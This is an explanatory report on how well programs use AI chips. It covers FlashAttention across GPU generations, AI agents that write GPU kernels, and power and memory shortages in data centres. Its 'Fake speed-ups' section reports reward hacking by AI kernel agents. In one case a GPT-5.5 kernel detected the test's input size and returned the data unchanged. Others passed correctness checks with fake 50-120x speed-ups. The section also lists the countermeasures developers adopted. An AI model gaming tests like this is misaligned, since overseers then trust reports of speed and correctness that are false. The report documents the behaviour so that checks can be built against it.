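Programmers can narrow the gap between the roofline and a program's actual speed, which can be enormous for a naive program. In a talk, the computer architect John Hennessy (2020) showed a matrix multiplication that ran 63,000 times faster after tuning than in plain Python on the same 18-core Intel processor. He credited the example to *There's plenty of room at the Top* (Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues, 2020). The speedup came in four steps, by factors of about 50, 7, 20 and 9, which multiply to 63,000.

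*The Scalability-Efficiency/Maintainability-Portability Trade-off in Simulation Software Engineering* (2016) describes a similar exercise with two matrices of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers. The simplest program, four lines long, is slow because it jumps around in memory instead of reading neighbouring numbers together. An early improved version did 0.5 billion operations per second. Dividing the matrices into blocks that fit in fast memory, and spreading the blocks over several cores, raised this to 12.7 billion. The programmers then wrote instructions by hand that apply one operation to several numbers at once, and reached almost half the processor's peak, which the paper calls an excellent result.

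People normally lose far less than a factor of 63,000 in speed. Hardly anyone multiplies large matrices in plain Python, because a few specialists have written fast versions that everyone else can call from a library. On the H100, such library code reaches 80 to 90% of the peak. Human skill matters more for operations that nobody has tuned yet and for new chips.

Leiserson and colleagues argue that software will have to supply more of the growth in computing speed as transistors stop shrinking. In their abstract, they say they expect these gains to be "opportunistic, uneven, and sporadic". The history of FlashAttention, a widely used program, fits that description well.

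### A new FlashAttention for each new chip

The program FlashAttention computes a language model's attention step. It first multiplies two matrices to get a score for every pair of tokens. An operation called softmax then uses exponentials to turn each token's scores into shares that add up to 100%. Finally, the program multiplies the shares by a third matrix to mix information from the tokens.

For a text of N tokens, each described by d numbers, the two matrix multiplications take 4N²d operations. A standard program writes the N² scores to the chip's main memory, reads them back for the softmax, then writes the resulting shares and reads those back too. At two bytes per number, that is 8N² bytes of traffic, or d/2 operations per byte. With a typical d of 128, this comes to 64 operations per byte. The H100 needs about 295 to reach its peak, so the standard program can reach at most 22% of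 it.

The first FlashAttention, from 2022, avoids most of this traffic by processing the scores in small tiles that stay on the chip. Softmax divides by the total of a token's scores, which isn't known until the last tile, so FlashAttention keeps a running total and corrects its earlier results whenever a larger score turns up. Ideally, the program only reads the three input matrices and writes the output, which takes 8Nd bytes. It then does N/2 operations per byte, or 4,096 for a text of 8,192 tokens. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) puts the actual speedup over standard programs at two to three times.

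The roofline therefore sets a limit for a particular program, and a better program for the same task can have a higher one. Jalapeño's 0.46% likewise applies to writing one token at a time for one user, and speculative decoding raises it.

Later versions of FlashAttention addressed limits inside the chip. The table shows the best 16-bit results for text without a mask, which is the easiest case. The B200 belongs to Blackwell, the generation after Hopper.

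| Version | Date | Chip | Trillion operations per second | Share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlashAttention-2 | 2023 | H100 | about 350 | 35% |
| FlashAttention-3 | July 2024 | H100 | 740 | 75% |
| FlashAttention-4 | March 2026 | B200 | 1,613 | 71% |
| Version by a team from Meta and Colfax Research | September 2026 | B200 | 1,787 | 79% |

The jump from 35% to 75% happened on the same chip, so it measures fairly directly what better programming can add. Shah, Bikshandi and colleagues (2024) explain in *FlashAttention-3* that the previous version still used matrix instructions from the older Ampere generation. It also ran its steps one after another, although the H100 has separate units for matrix multiplication and exponentials that can work at the same time.

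Attention needs 512 matrix operations for each exponential when the head dimension, d, is 128. The H100 computes exponentials 256 times more slowly than it does matrix operations, so the exponentials take half as long in total as the matrix multiplications. If the two steps alternate, the matrix units can be busy at most two-thirds of the time. FlashAttention-3 splits the work between two groups of threads, so that one can compute exponentials while the other uses the matrix units. In one test, this change alone raised the speed from 570 trillion operations per second to between 620 and 640 trillion.

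Blackwell made this imbalance worse. In *FlashAttention-4*, Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues (2026) calculate that its matrix units do twice as many operations per clock cycle as Hopper's, while its exponential units are no faster. Exponentials now take as long as the matrix multiplications. Programmers also couldn't run the old code unchanged, because Hopper's matrix instructions do not work on Blackwell. *FlashAttention-4* approximates some of the exponentials with polynomials, which the chip can compute on its ordinary multiply-and-add units. It also skips corrections to the running total when they would make little difference.

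Shah and colleagues mentioned Blackwell's 4-bit arithmetic in July 2024, and *FlashAttention-4* appeared 20 months later. Buyers had fast attention in the meantime, since the new program was at most 1.3 times as fast as Nvidia's own library. It was up to 2.7 times as fast as a version in Triton, a simpler language for GPU programs. The Triton comparison is more relevant to ordinary programmers, who rarely have months to spend on one operation.

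Most recently, *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (Stashuk, Yu and Shah, 2026) removed the corrections altogether and used a rougher approximation for all the exponentials. In its tests, the best result rose from 1,583 to 1,787 trillion operations per second, but some precision was lost. The largest relative error in one of the quantities used to update the model's weights grew from about 0.24% to 1.5%.

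That program has very little idle time left. In one profile, the matrix units were active for 2,048 of 2,125 clock cycles, or 96%. The program still reached only 79% of the advertised peak in its best test, probably because the chip lowers its clock speed to stay within its power limit, which would keep even perfect code below 100%.

Less favourable cases leave far more capacity unused. A language model computes each token using only the tokens before it, so the program masks out the rest. With this mask and texts of 1,024 tokens, FlashAttention-4 reached 32% of the peak in the forward calculation and 22% in the backward calculation, which is also required for training. The new version made the masked forward calculation slightly slower on average.

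Chip designers can remove some of these problems. Nvidia's B300 computes exponentials twice as fast as the B200, so approximating them should help less on the newer chip. Some of the work on FlashAttention-4 may therefore be useful for only one generation of chips.

### Why programming chips became harder

Until the mid-2000s, each new processor ran at a higher clock speed, so existing programs became faster without any changes. Then heat ended the rapid rise in clock speeds, and designers used their extra transistors for more cores and specialised units. In a keynote, Intel (2020) divided this history into a megahertz era, a multi-core era and an architecture era, and acknowledged on one slide that "we haven’t fully exploited what was given to us by Moore!"

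A program for such chips must keep many units busy at once. The H100 has 132 processors, each with four matrix units. If a program divides its work into 132 equal pieces, all the processors can finish together. With 133 pieces, one must wait for a second round, and average use falls to about half. In one step of Meta's Llama 3 model, Siavashi and colleagues found only 96 pieces, so 36 processors were idle. By Amdahl's law, any step that a program cannot divide limits the benefit of adding processors.

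Programmers also have to manage how data moves. A conventional processor copies recently used data into its cache automatically. In the fastest GPU programs, the programmer chooses what to put in a small memory next to each processor, which holds 228 kilobytes on the H100. Blackwell added another 256 kilobytes per processor for the results of matrix operations, which the programmer must also allocate. The newest attention program uses nearly all of both, so an improvement that needs more space in one place may force a change elsewhere.

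Since Hopper, the units that copy data and multiply matrices can run asynchronously, so a program can start an operation and continue without waiting for it to finish. This lets operations overlap, as in FlashAttention-3. But the programmer must add waits where needed so that no step uses a result before it is ready or overwrites data that another step still needs. Missing a wait can produce wrong answers, and adding too many leaves units idle.

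The best arrangement is hard to work out in advance. According to *Sim-FA* (2026), existing simulators do not handle asynchronous execution well, and the developers of FlashAttention-3 chose their final settings by measuring different versions. Experience with one chip may not carry over to another, even within a generation. *MpFA* (2026) reports that attention programs for the consumer version of Blackwell cannot fully use the data-centre version, which needs a different design.

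Better tools make some of this easier. Zadouri and colleagues wrote FlashAttention-4 in a language embedded in Python that translates programs into machine code 20 to 30 times faster than the usual C++ approach, so programmers can test more ideas in a day. Hardware design can help too. Unlike most AI accelerators, Jalapeño has cores with an ordinary cache, which reduces the delays that programmers must hide. Even so, some of its hand-tuned kernels are about 3,000 lines long, and OpenAI now leaves much of this work to AI.

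### Utilisation in whole training runs

A training run includes much more than attention, so a fast attention program alone doesn't guarantee high utilisation. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives an MFU of 21% for the main training stage of a language model on Nvidia's B300 chips. The system needed time to get back to full speed after each restart, which lowered the average to 18% and lengthened training by about a sixth.

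Smaller training runs can do better. *Neurograf v1* (2026) describes a family of Romanian language models trained on four H100s. Utilisation was 48 to 52% for the models with 560 million to 3.2 billion weights, but lower for the largest, with 6 billion, and only 12% for the smallest, with 160 million. Low figures date back to at least 2021, when a network that used 14.8% of a TPU's peak led Zhang and colleagues to develop FAST.

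Percentages of peak can be misleading when chips have different peaks. Beam's 21% is a share of 2,250 trillion operations per second, so each B300 did about 470 trillion useful operations per second. If Neurograf's developers used the usual H100 peak of 989 trillion, their 50% comes to about 490 trillion. In that case, the newer chips did roughly as much useful work per second as the older ones, despite a peak more than twice as high.

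That comparison can't show whether Beam's developers programmed their chips badly. Beam uses only part of its weights for each token, which makes it harder to keep the arithmetic units busy, and large runs also lose time exchanging data between chips. To isolate the effect of skill, several teams would have to train the same model on the same number of identical chips. But the two runs show that buyers can't assume a chip with twice the peak performance will train models twice as fast.

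### The hardware lottery

Hardware also influences which ideas people choose to work on in the first place. In a 2020 essay, the machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker used the term "hardware lottery" to describe how an idea may succeed because it suits existing chips, even if another idea is better. For example, a lack of powerful enough chips held back neural networks for decades.

Before FlashAttention, researchers had proposed approximate methods that do less arithmetic than exact attention. Exact attention could compete with them on speed once FlashAttention had adapted it to the GPU's memory, according to *Not All Attention Is Equal*. So a method can look slow simply because nobody has written a good program for it. A researcher who spends a week programming a new method may be comparing it with one that specialists have tuned for years.

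Chip design can strengthen the advantage of established ideas. Designers put most of their effort into the operations that current models use most, usually matrix multiplication. According to figures in the two FlashAttention papers, the B200 does about 2.3 times as many matrix operations per second as the H100, but only about 13% more exponentials. A new kind of model that relied mainly on exponentials would therefore run only slightly faster on the newer chip. That would give researchers less reason to work on such a model and Nvidia less reason to build chips for it.

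Utilisation measures how well a program fits a chip, not how good the underlying idea is, so a model that uses 5% of a chip may still be more useful than one that uses 50%. Developers still have good reason to care about the percentage, because they pay for the whole chip. *EvoSkillRec* describes an automated search for better recommendation models that takes model FLOPs utilisation (MFU) into account, partly because the existing model's MFU was only 1.43%. Such a search will favour models that suit today's GPUs.

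## Can AI write the programs that make full use of new chips?

FlashAttention's developers needed many months to adapt one operation to each new generation of GPU. Since 2025, language-model agents have begun to do similar work. They can write correct kernels for nearly all the operations in common benchmarks, usually faster than standard software, and OpenAI reports that some of its AI-written kernels outperform those written by its own experts. But AI-written kernels do not yet make full use of the hardware. On a demanding Nvidia benchmark, kernels from a leading AI system run at roughly a quarter to two-fifths of the speed the hardware would allow, and large speed-ups in single kernels tend to produce smaller speed-ups in a complete model.

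### Why kernels suit automated search

The specification for a kernel is usually precise, because it is a short, slower program in PyTorch, the software in which most researchers write neural networks. An agent can run both programs on the same random inputs and compare the outputs. Agents that design chips often have no such reference and must work out what an ambiguous document means. Speed is also easy to measure, because the agent can time the kernel on the real chip instead of relying on a simulator or a proxy measure. A failed kernel wastes a few minutes of computing, which is much less serious than having to make new masks for a faulty chip.

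There is also more of this work than experts can do. Meta uses Nvidia and AMD chips, as well as its own MTIA accelerators, to rank advertisements. Its paper *KernelEvolve* (2025) reports that an expert takes two to eight weeks to tune the kernel for one operation on one type of chip, and that new hardware arrives every 12 to 18 months. At five weeks each, one expert would need about 290 years to tune 1,000 kernels for three types of chip, and the chips would be obsolete long before then.

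### One search, step by step

Amazon's CompoundingKernel led three public rankings of kernels for Nvidia's B200 in November 2026. All its agents run on Claude Opus 5.5, and they start with only the PyTorch definition of each problem. Qu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CompoundingKernel*, describe a loop with four steps:

1. A controller agent reads an archive of the correct kernels found so far. It picks one to improve, or asks for a new design, and writes an instruction for another agent.
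2. That agent edits the code, compiles it and times it on a B200.
3. Test programs that the agents do not control compare the kernel's output with the reference.
4. If the output is correct, the system stores the kernel in the archive with its timings and a link to the kernel it came from.

The controller can build on slow kernels, not just the fastest one. In one problem, a layer of a language model that uses 4-bit numbers, a kernel ran 9.71 times as fast as Nvidia's baseline. The controller had an agent rewrite the kernel's attention step for Blackwell's new matrix instructions, and the speed fell to 1.52 times the baseline. The next agent found that the new code needed more registers than were available, so data spilled into slower memory. Fixing this raised the speed to 7.10 times the baseline. A third agent moved the new attention step into the best kernel so far, raising that kernel's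 speed from 12.93 to 13.97 times the baseline. Later versions reached 27.36 times.

A search that kept only improvements would have discarded the rewrite at 1.52. The rewrite made only a modest difference, though, because the best kernel with no link to it reached 24.87, about 9% slower than the best kernel linked to it. Amazon's GPUs also ran at a higher clock speed than those used for the official benchmark, where the submitted version reached 20.67 times the baseline.

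The number of attempts mattered more than how well the controller chose among the kernels. In an earlier test on 38 problems, Qu and colleagues compared the controller with a conventional search formula. Given the same time, the controller found the faster kernel on 35 problems because it made 2.4 times as many correct attempts, but it did so on only 15 when both methods had the same number of attempts.

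At one stage, agents queued for GPUs that were busy only 13% of the time, because each agent kept its GPU reserved while its code compiled. Removing this delay and several others raised the number of kernels tested per hour 3.6-fold. Adding more agents would probably just have lengthened the queue.

### From under 20% to nearly 100% on KernelBench

KernelBench, released in February 2025, is the best-known test of AI kernel writing. It has 250 tasks in three levels. Level 1 has 100 single operations, such as a matrix multiplication. Level 2 has 100 short sequences of operations, where a kernel can save memory traffic by combining several steps. Level 3 has 50 complete neural networks. For each task, the language model receives PyTorch code and writes a replacement, which must match the PyTorch code's output on five random inputs.

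Ouyang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *KernelBench*, score the results with

fast_p = (tasks with a correct kernel more than p times as fast as the baseline) / (all tasks).

If a model wrote correct kernels for 200 of the 250 tasks, and 100 of them ran faster than PyTorch, fast₀ would be 80% and fast₁ would be 40%. If 25 were more than twice as fast, fast₂ would be 10%.

At launch, even the best models beat PyTorch on fewer than 20% of tasks. OpenAI's o1 did so on 10% of Level 1 tasks, 24% of Level 2 tasks and 12% of Level 3 tasks. Many kernels crashed or gave wrong answers, perhaps because the models' training data contained so little code of this kind. CUDA, Nvidia's language for programming GPUs, makes up only 0.073% of a large public collection of training code. When models could use error messages and timings to try again, the best scores rose to 43%, 72% and 18%.

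A year later, a specially trained model had almost reached the maximum. *CUDA Agent* (Dai, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained it with reinforcement learning on 6,000 practice problems. The model received −1 point for a wrong kernel, 1 for a correct one, 2 if the correct kernel was more than 5% faster than ordinary PyTorch, and 3 if it was also more than 5% faster than torch.compile, PyTorch's optimising compiler. Rewarding the speed-up itself worked less well, because some operations are much easier to speed up than others.

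With up to 200 rounds of editing and testing, CUDA Agent beat torch.compile on 97% of Level 1 tasks, 100% of Level 2 and 90% of Level 3. These figures come from the detailed results, and those in the abstract are slightly higher. CUDA Agent's correct kernels were on average 2.11 times as fast as torch.compile's. Claude Opus 4.5, a general model, beat torch.compile on 66% of all tasks.

PyTorch may have been too slow a baseline, however. KernelBench normally runs it with full 32-bit arithmetic. Nvidia's GPUs since the Ampere generation can instead round the numbers slightly and multiply them on much faster matrix units, a mode called TF32. PyTorch users can switch it on with one line of code, and it makes some matrix multiplications up to eight times as fast. A generated kernel that uses the matrix units will therefore look impressive next to a baseline that doesn't.

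In *KernelBench-Verified*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) switched this mode on for PyTorch and added stricter correctness tests. The average speed of GPT-5.5's kernels fell from 1.43 times PyTorch's to 0.88 times, so on average they were slower than the software they were meant to replace. GPT-5.5 was still the best of seven models. At Level 2, nearly all of the fall came from the fairer PyTorch baseline rather than the stricter tests.

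Each model in that study wrote five separate kernels per task without feedback, so the result is weak evidence about agents that can test and revise hundreds of times. CUDA Agent was not among the seven models, so these figures don't show how much of its lead would remain against the fairer baseline.

### How close to the hardware's limit?

A kernel that doubles PyTorch's speed could still leave most of the chip's capacity unused. *SOLAR* (2026) calculates a roofline limit for each KernelBench task. On average, the limit is 4.3 times PyTorch's speed at Level 1, 21.6 times at Level 2 and 54.6 times at Level 3.

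Nvidia built a benchmark around this limit, with 235 tasks from 124 recent AI models. Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026), in *SOL-ExecBench*, give each kernel a score that depends on its running time, the time of an optimised baseline and the shortest time the hardware allows:

score = (baseline − limit) / ((kernel − limit) + (baseline − limit)).

A kernel that only matches the baseline scores 0.5, and a perfect one scores 1. A kernel can score close to 1 and still be much slower than a perfect one. Suppose the baseline takes 38 microseconds, a perfect kernel would take 1 and a new kernel takes 4.1. The new kernel scores 37/40.1, or 0.92, although a perfect kernel would be about four times as fast.

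CompoundingKernel's results on the low-precision tasks look much like this example. Qu and colleagues report its average speeds and approximate limits for three groups of tasks, and the last column shows the ratio of the two.

| Tasks | CompoundingKernel (baseline = 1) | Perfect kernel (baseline = 1) | Share of possible speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single operations | 4.0 | about 10 | 40% |
| Combined operations | 3.6 | about 10 | 36% |
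| Low-precision operations | 9.2 | about 38 | 24% |

Part of this gap will never close, because the limit leaves out unavoidable delays. More searching may not close the rest quickly. The first 2% of CompoundingKernel's attempts produced 81% of its total gain in score.

### Fake speed-ups

An AI system searching for speed will also find faults in the test, as ArchAgent did when it exploited a missing check in a cache simulator. Researchers call this reward hacking. An early and much-discussed case was the AI CUDA Engineer, which the Japanese company Sakana AI presented in 2025. Dai and colleagues say it engaged in reward hacking. Sakana's follow-up, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (2025), gives examples of kernels that passed KernelBench's checks with fake speed-ups of 50 to 120 times.

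Sakana's public archive of about 30,000 kernels remained useful, but other researchers had to filter it. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) used an automatic reviewer to check the fastest supposedly correct kernel for each of 59 problems. If the kernel gamed the test or simply called PyTorch, the reviewer rejected it and checked the next fastest.

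In Zhang and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.5 produced a particularly simple fake for ReLU, an operation that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers alone. KernelBench's random inputs all lie between 0 and 1, so the right answer is always the same as the input. GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that checked for the size of the test data and returned the data unchanged. The kernel passed and scored a speed-up of 374 times.

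Another trick is to return the correct answer without calculating anything, which a kernel may be able to do if the test computes that answer first and leaves it in the GPU's memory. Qu and colleagues mention an early agent's result that came from reusing the reference program's memory in roughly this way.

Nvidia flagged 14.5% of its own agent's submissions on SOL-ExecBench for reward hacking. Developers have responded to such behavior with various checks.

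| Weakness in a test | Check | Used by |
|---|---|---|
| All the inputs are small positive numbers | Repeat with negative, larger and near-zero numbers | Zhang and colleagues |
| The kernel can call PyTorch's own functions | Block those functions | Dai and colleagues |
| The agent can edit the test | Lock the test files | Dai and colleagues |
| Earlier runs leave useful data in the cache | Clear the cache | Lin and colleagues |
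| The kernel may fail on sizes outside the test | Try other sizes and extreme values | Qu and colleagues |

Developers disagree about what counts as cheating. Zhang and colleagues vary the numbers in the data but not its size, because programmers legitimately write kernels for one size. Qu and colleagues also want their kernels to work on sizes that the benchmark doesn't include. A company that always runs the same model may not need this, but someone who publishes a kernel for general use does.

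A kernel may have to be much slower to pass stricter checks. One of Amazon's kernels passed the official test at 1.62 times the baseline's speed but produced numbers too large for its 16-bit format when the inputs were extreme. The team replaced it with a reliable version that was less than half as fast as the baseline at the time.

Even good tests cover only a sample of the possible inputs. Amazon's team looked for tools that could prove its kernels correct, but the ones it examined cannot model Blackwell's asynchronous matrix operations. The median kernel has about 7,000 lines, and Qu and colleagues say a person can't audit kernels that long as fast as agents write them. An engineer could presumably still study one important kernel in detail, and code reviews remain worthwhile. One review rejected a kernel that had passed every automatic check but used an existing library to do the real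 work.

### Inside a complete model

A fast kernel is only useful if it works inside a complete model. *FastKernels* (Oliaro, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used 6,900 agent-hours to test five kernel-writing agents against the kernels that companies use to serve models. The agents' kernels were 1.6 to 6.6 times as fast when run alone, but complete models became at most 1.25 times as fast. Amdahl's law explains much of the difference. If a kernel takes up 30% of a model's running time and becomes three times as fast, the whole model becomes 1.25 times as fast.

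Many kernels also stopped working when combined. Only 20% of the winning sets ran correctly without changes. Of the best kernels for whole layers of a model, 37% broke when the agents' own versions of the smaller operations replaced the production ones. Tests on isolated kernels also ranked the agents wrongly. Anthropic's Claude Code matched or beat Nvidia's KDA in those tests, but KDA scored three times as high on a combined measure of speed, correctness and coverage in complete models.

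A 25% gain is still valuable to a company with 10,000 GPUs, since it is equivalent to adding 2,500 more. But it is far smaller than the 6.6-fold improvement a buyer might expect from the benchmark.

Meta already uses AI-written kernels in production, where having a kernel at all can matter more than how fast it runs. Meta's advertising models use over 200 operations to prepare data before the neural network runs. If an accelerator lacks a kernel for even one of them, Meta may have to prepare the data on separate ordinary servers. For one model, 99% of requests finished within 97 milliseconds when separate servers prepared the data, compared with 61 milliseconds when the program making the request did so. Meta's limit is under 100 milliseconds.

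Meta's KernelEvolve resembles Amazon's loop. It selects a promising kernel, has a language model rewrite it, tests the result and scores it by its speed relative to PyTorch. The models' training data included no public code for Meta's own chip, so the system gives them documentation and examples. Such material probably helps less on familiar hardware. When Qu and colleagues made their agents consult reference material for Nvidia's GPUs, the kernels did not get measurably faster.

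Meta reports that KernelEvolve cut development time from weeks to hours and that its kernels run 1.25 to 17 times as fast as PyTorch versions. It produced correct kernels for 160 PyTorch operations on all three types of chip. The 17-fold gain was for one operation on Meta's own accelerator, where the PyTorch version may have been poorly tuned, so the correct kernels for all 160 operations are better evidence that AI can make an unfamiliar chip usable.

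### A chip for AI programmers

Meta built KernelEvolve for chips that already existed, but OpenAI designed Jalapeño from the start so that AI could program it. If AI can do programming that people would find too laborious, designers can choose hardware they would otherwise have to reject. Jalapeño is the strongest case so far for this idea.

A Jalapeño program specifies which data each core keeps nearby, when cores exchange data and when they wait for each other. AI then starts from kernels that already give correct answers and searches for the best way to distribute and schedule the work. This would be onerous for a person, according to ServeTheHome's account of the Hot Chips talk.

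OpenAI describes Jalapeño as a clear and predictable target for programmers, but Shan and colleagues point out that its cores use an ordinary cache. A program must therefore request data early enough for it to arrive on time, which is harder to reason about than the explicit copying that other accelerators use. Both may be right, since communication between cores can be predictable while the timing within a core is not. Shan and colleagues think OpenAI accepted this difficulty on purpose, building hardware with a high maximum speed and leaving Codex, its coding agent, to find the kernels that approach that speed.

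The first results are promising. For selected attention and mixture-of-experts blocks in OpenAI's GPT-OSS model, AI-generated code ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as existing code written by human experts. OpenAI's team also used Codex to bring three open-weight models, apparently GPT-OSS, DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2.5, to high performance within two months, although none was in the original production plan.

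DeepSeek R1 was a good test because it uses an unusual form of attention for which OpenAI had no kernel of its own. Shan and colleagues report that Codex wrote efficient kernels for it without help from OpenAI's kernel engineers, and that the chip's throughput more than doubled at some settings in under two weeks.

OpenAI acknowledges that the speedup of 1.5 to 1.8 times applies only to the selected blocks. The experts' code was probably less polished than code like FlashAttention, because the team had worked with the finished chips for only about three months. OpenAI's comparison of the AI's code with the experts' also doesn't show what share of the chip's peak performance either reaches.

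Outsiders have checked only some of OpenAI's figures. Shan and colleagues watched some of the benchmark runs and confirmed that the models answered maths questions about as well on Jalapeño as on Nvidia's chips, so the kernels were not gaining speed by noticeably degrading the answers. The benchmark used single exchanges with about 8,000 tokens of prompt and 1,000 tokens of answer. Shan and colleagues say this is much easier to tune for than long conversations with many steps, which they had not yet seen Jalapeño run in their own benchmark.

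Engineers also guided the early kernel work, though OpenAI later automated more of it with a larger internal version of Codex. The two months are therefore best read as the time a skilled team needed with powerful AI, not the time AI would need alone.

### Do programming languages and compilers still matter?

Shan and colleagues write that if Jalapeño succeeds, it will be a strong signal that the industry has been wrong to obsess over programming models and "perfect, universal compilers". A programming model is the set of concepts that programmers use to describe work to a chip. A universal compiler would turn one program into fast code for any chip. Makers of new chips have wanted both because Nvidia's customers already have years of software written in CUDA. If AI can quickly write fast kernels for a new chip, its maker has less need to offer either.

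Amazon's results give this view some support, because agents that could make enough attempts mostly did not use a simpler language. Of CompoundingKernel's 235 final kernels, 214 are in CUDA C++ and only six are in the simpler Triton. The source code of 94% of the kernels contains PTX, instructions close to machine code.

Jalapeño is evidence against the broader conclusion. OpenAI programs the chip in Gluon, its own language, which builds on Triton. Gluon gives programmers more control over the hardware but keeps Triton's way of dividing up the work. It also describes mathematically how data are arranged on the chip, so it can convert between arrangements in a provably correct way. An agent that uses these conversions has fewer opportunities to make mistakes. OpenAI also says that the chip's clear structure makes it practical for AI to program, so a good programming model seems to help AI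 as well as people.

Other developers have made similar choices. KernelEvolve mainly writes Triton because a compiler can translate it for Nvidia, AMD and Meta's own chips. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* proposes a specialised language to make kernel-writing agents more efficient, which suggests that the choice of language still matters.

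Compilers also take much less time and computing power than a long search by AI agents. Amazon ran more than a thousand agents at once to improve 235 kernels, and one agent in the *FastKernels* study used up to 2,500 agent-hours on 11 models. That may be worthwhile for a kernel that runs on thousands of chips all day. A researcher who wants to try a new operation for an afternoon is better off with a compiler, even if its code is only half as fast. So AI probably reduces the need for a perfect compiler more than the need for a good one. The maker of a new chip could offer a compiler that produces correct and reasonably fast code, then use agents to tune the few kernels that take up most of the running time.

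## Is human skill what limits the use of advanced chips?

Human skill limits what people get out of advanced chips, but it is probably not the tightest limit for the largest buyers in 2026. Those companies have trouble getting enough electricity, and memory chips are scarce. Better programs still help them, because a program that keeps chips busier gets more work out of the same power. Data centres also have uses for faster chips, because their customers want more computing than they can buy. But people already struggle to check all the code that AI writes, and the same problem could hold back AI-designed chips.

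### How several limits can bind at once

A limit is a binding constraint if relaxing it would raise output while everything else stayed the same. More than one limit can pass this test. The useful work that a data centre does per second is

min(N, P/w) × t × u × peak performance of one chip,

where N is the number of chips, P is the power available for them, w is the power each one draws, t is the share of the time they are running programs, and u is their utilisation during that time.

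An operator with 10,000 chips but only enough power for 8,000 gains nothing from 2,000 more of the same kind. But raising t or u increases output whether the operator is short of chips or of power, because both multiply everything else.

The table assumes that a data centre has more chips than it can power and that its programs reach 40% utilisation. The data centre's present output is set to 100.

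| Change | Output |
|---|---|
| 25% more chips of the same kind | 100 |
| 25% more power | 125 |
| 50% utilisation, same power per chip | 125 |
| 50% utilisation, 10% more power per chip | 114 |
| 50% utilisation and 25% more power, same power per chip | 156 |

The 10% in the fourth row is illustrative, but busier chips usually draw more power, so better programs normally add somewhat less output than the utilisation figures suggest. The last row shows that extra power makes skill more valuable, because the same improvement in the programs adds 31 points to the larger data centre's output and 25 to the smaller one's.

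A company that is short of power can also replace its chips with more efficient ones. Shan and colleagues estimate, based on Nvidia's performance claims, that a rack of its new Vera Rubin chips delivers 5.4 times the performance per megawatt of a GB200 rack. On that figure, replacing GB200 racks with Vera Rubin racks would multiply output by 5.4 with the same power, while adding more GB200 racks wouldn't help because there would be no power to run them.

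### Chips that wait for electricity

According to Shan and colleagues, OpenAI has enough money and floor space for more chips, but not enough data-centre power. Nvidia made a similar claim about the industry at Hot Chips in August 2026: "The data center is power limited today." Nvidia has a commercial reason to stress this, because a buyer who is short of power is less likely to choose a cheaper, less efficient chip. But Amazon's recent experience supports the claim.

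In October 2026, Business Insider reported on internal emails from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. AWS expected to receive about $5 billion worth of Nvidia GB300 racks in August and another $3 billion every month after that. Some of this equipment was in warehouses because certain data centres could not power it. IBTimes UK's *Amazon Is Buying Billions in AI Chips It Can't Turn On* points out that this doesn't mean all the racks are idle. Amazon describes keeping finished hardware near its destination as good practice, and ordering early can secure scarce chips. However, Infobae's *Amazon guarda en depósitos servidores de IA por USD 5.000 millones* (2026) reports that at least one AWS team had no clear plan for getting its racks into data centres.

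The industry calls such chips "dark GPUs". Singh (2026), in *Explained*, defines them as GPUs that a company has bought but cannot switch on or fully use, and lists unfinished buildings and poor system design as causes, along with lack of power. Infobae cites Ed Zitron, a critic of the AI boom, who estimated in September that $200 billion to $300 billion worth of chips might be in storage or without power. That would be 30 to 45% of the $670 billion that four of the largest technology companies were expected to invest in 2026, according to Mint's *Big tech strikes gold with AI, but at a steep cost*. That total also pays for buildings. Zitron's estimate looks high, but emails from one company are not enough to confirm it or rule it out.

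Demand for power will keep growing. A GB300 rack holds 72 GPUs and can need up to 142 kilowatts, or about 2 kilowatts per GPU. AWS and Nvidia plan to install another two million GPUs in 2027 and 2028. At that rate, these would need about 4 gigawatts, not counting building cooling. The figure could be quite different, because the companies have not said what they count as one GPU. TechRadar's *1.58-million-staff Amazon will soon have more Nvidia GPUs than employees* notes that Nvidia has at times counted each die as a GPU, and that a Rubin Ultra package will contain four dies.

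New data centres are running late. The research firm Sightline Climate expected shortages of power and grid equipment to delay 30 to 50% of those planned for 2026, according to Semafor's *Data centers hit by power delays, equipment shortages* (2026). The share delayed may be even higher. Sims reports in *Nearly half of US data centers planned for 2026 are facing delays* that American projects due to open by the end of the year totalled at least 16 gigawatts, but only about 5 gigawatts was under construction. Building usually takes 12 to 18 months. Morgan Stanley expects US data centres to be 32 gigawatts short of power through 2028.

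Companies can get around some of these delays by spending money. *Denser Racks and Grid Delays Force an Infrastructure Rethink* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Crusoe, which builds AI data centres, put up a 300-megawatt gas plant at its campus in Abilene, Texas, while it waited for more power from the grid. But gas plants and data centres also need people to build them. An AWS manager told his staff that west Texas has so few qualified plumbers and electricians that Amazon would have to build housing for construction workers to live in during the two or three years a project takes. In this case, the human skill that limits the use of advanced chips is plumbing and electrical work rather than programming.

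### Too few memory chips

A shortage of memory takes effect earlier than a shortage of power, because a manufacturer can't finish an accelerator without high-bandwidth memory. According to Mint, demand from AI companies has pushed memory prices up steeply, and fibre-optic cable, water for cooling chip factories and land for data centres are scarce too.

Samsung, one of the three main suppliers, expects the gap between supply and demand for AI memory to widen in 2027, according to Techzine's *Quarterly results*. Samsung profits from high prices, so its forecast is not neutral, but the price rises show that memory is already scarce.

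What limits the use of advanced chips varies by company and even by site. More memory would help a cloud company that has power and an empty hall but cannot get enough accelerators, but it would not help an Amazon data centre whose racks are already waiting in a warehouse for power. If Amazon's sites get that power, the company could be short of accelerators instead within a couple of years.

### Power lost inside the data centre

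Operators also lose some of the power they get. In TechRadar's *Data centers use as little as 60% of power consumed*, Rod Evans, a vice president at Nvidia, breaks down the power use of a one-gigawatt data centre. Cooling, power distribution and conversion take 20%. Wrongly configured racks, failures and restarts waste another 10%. That leaves 70% for AI work, or as little as 60% in some data centres.

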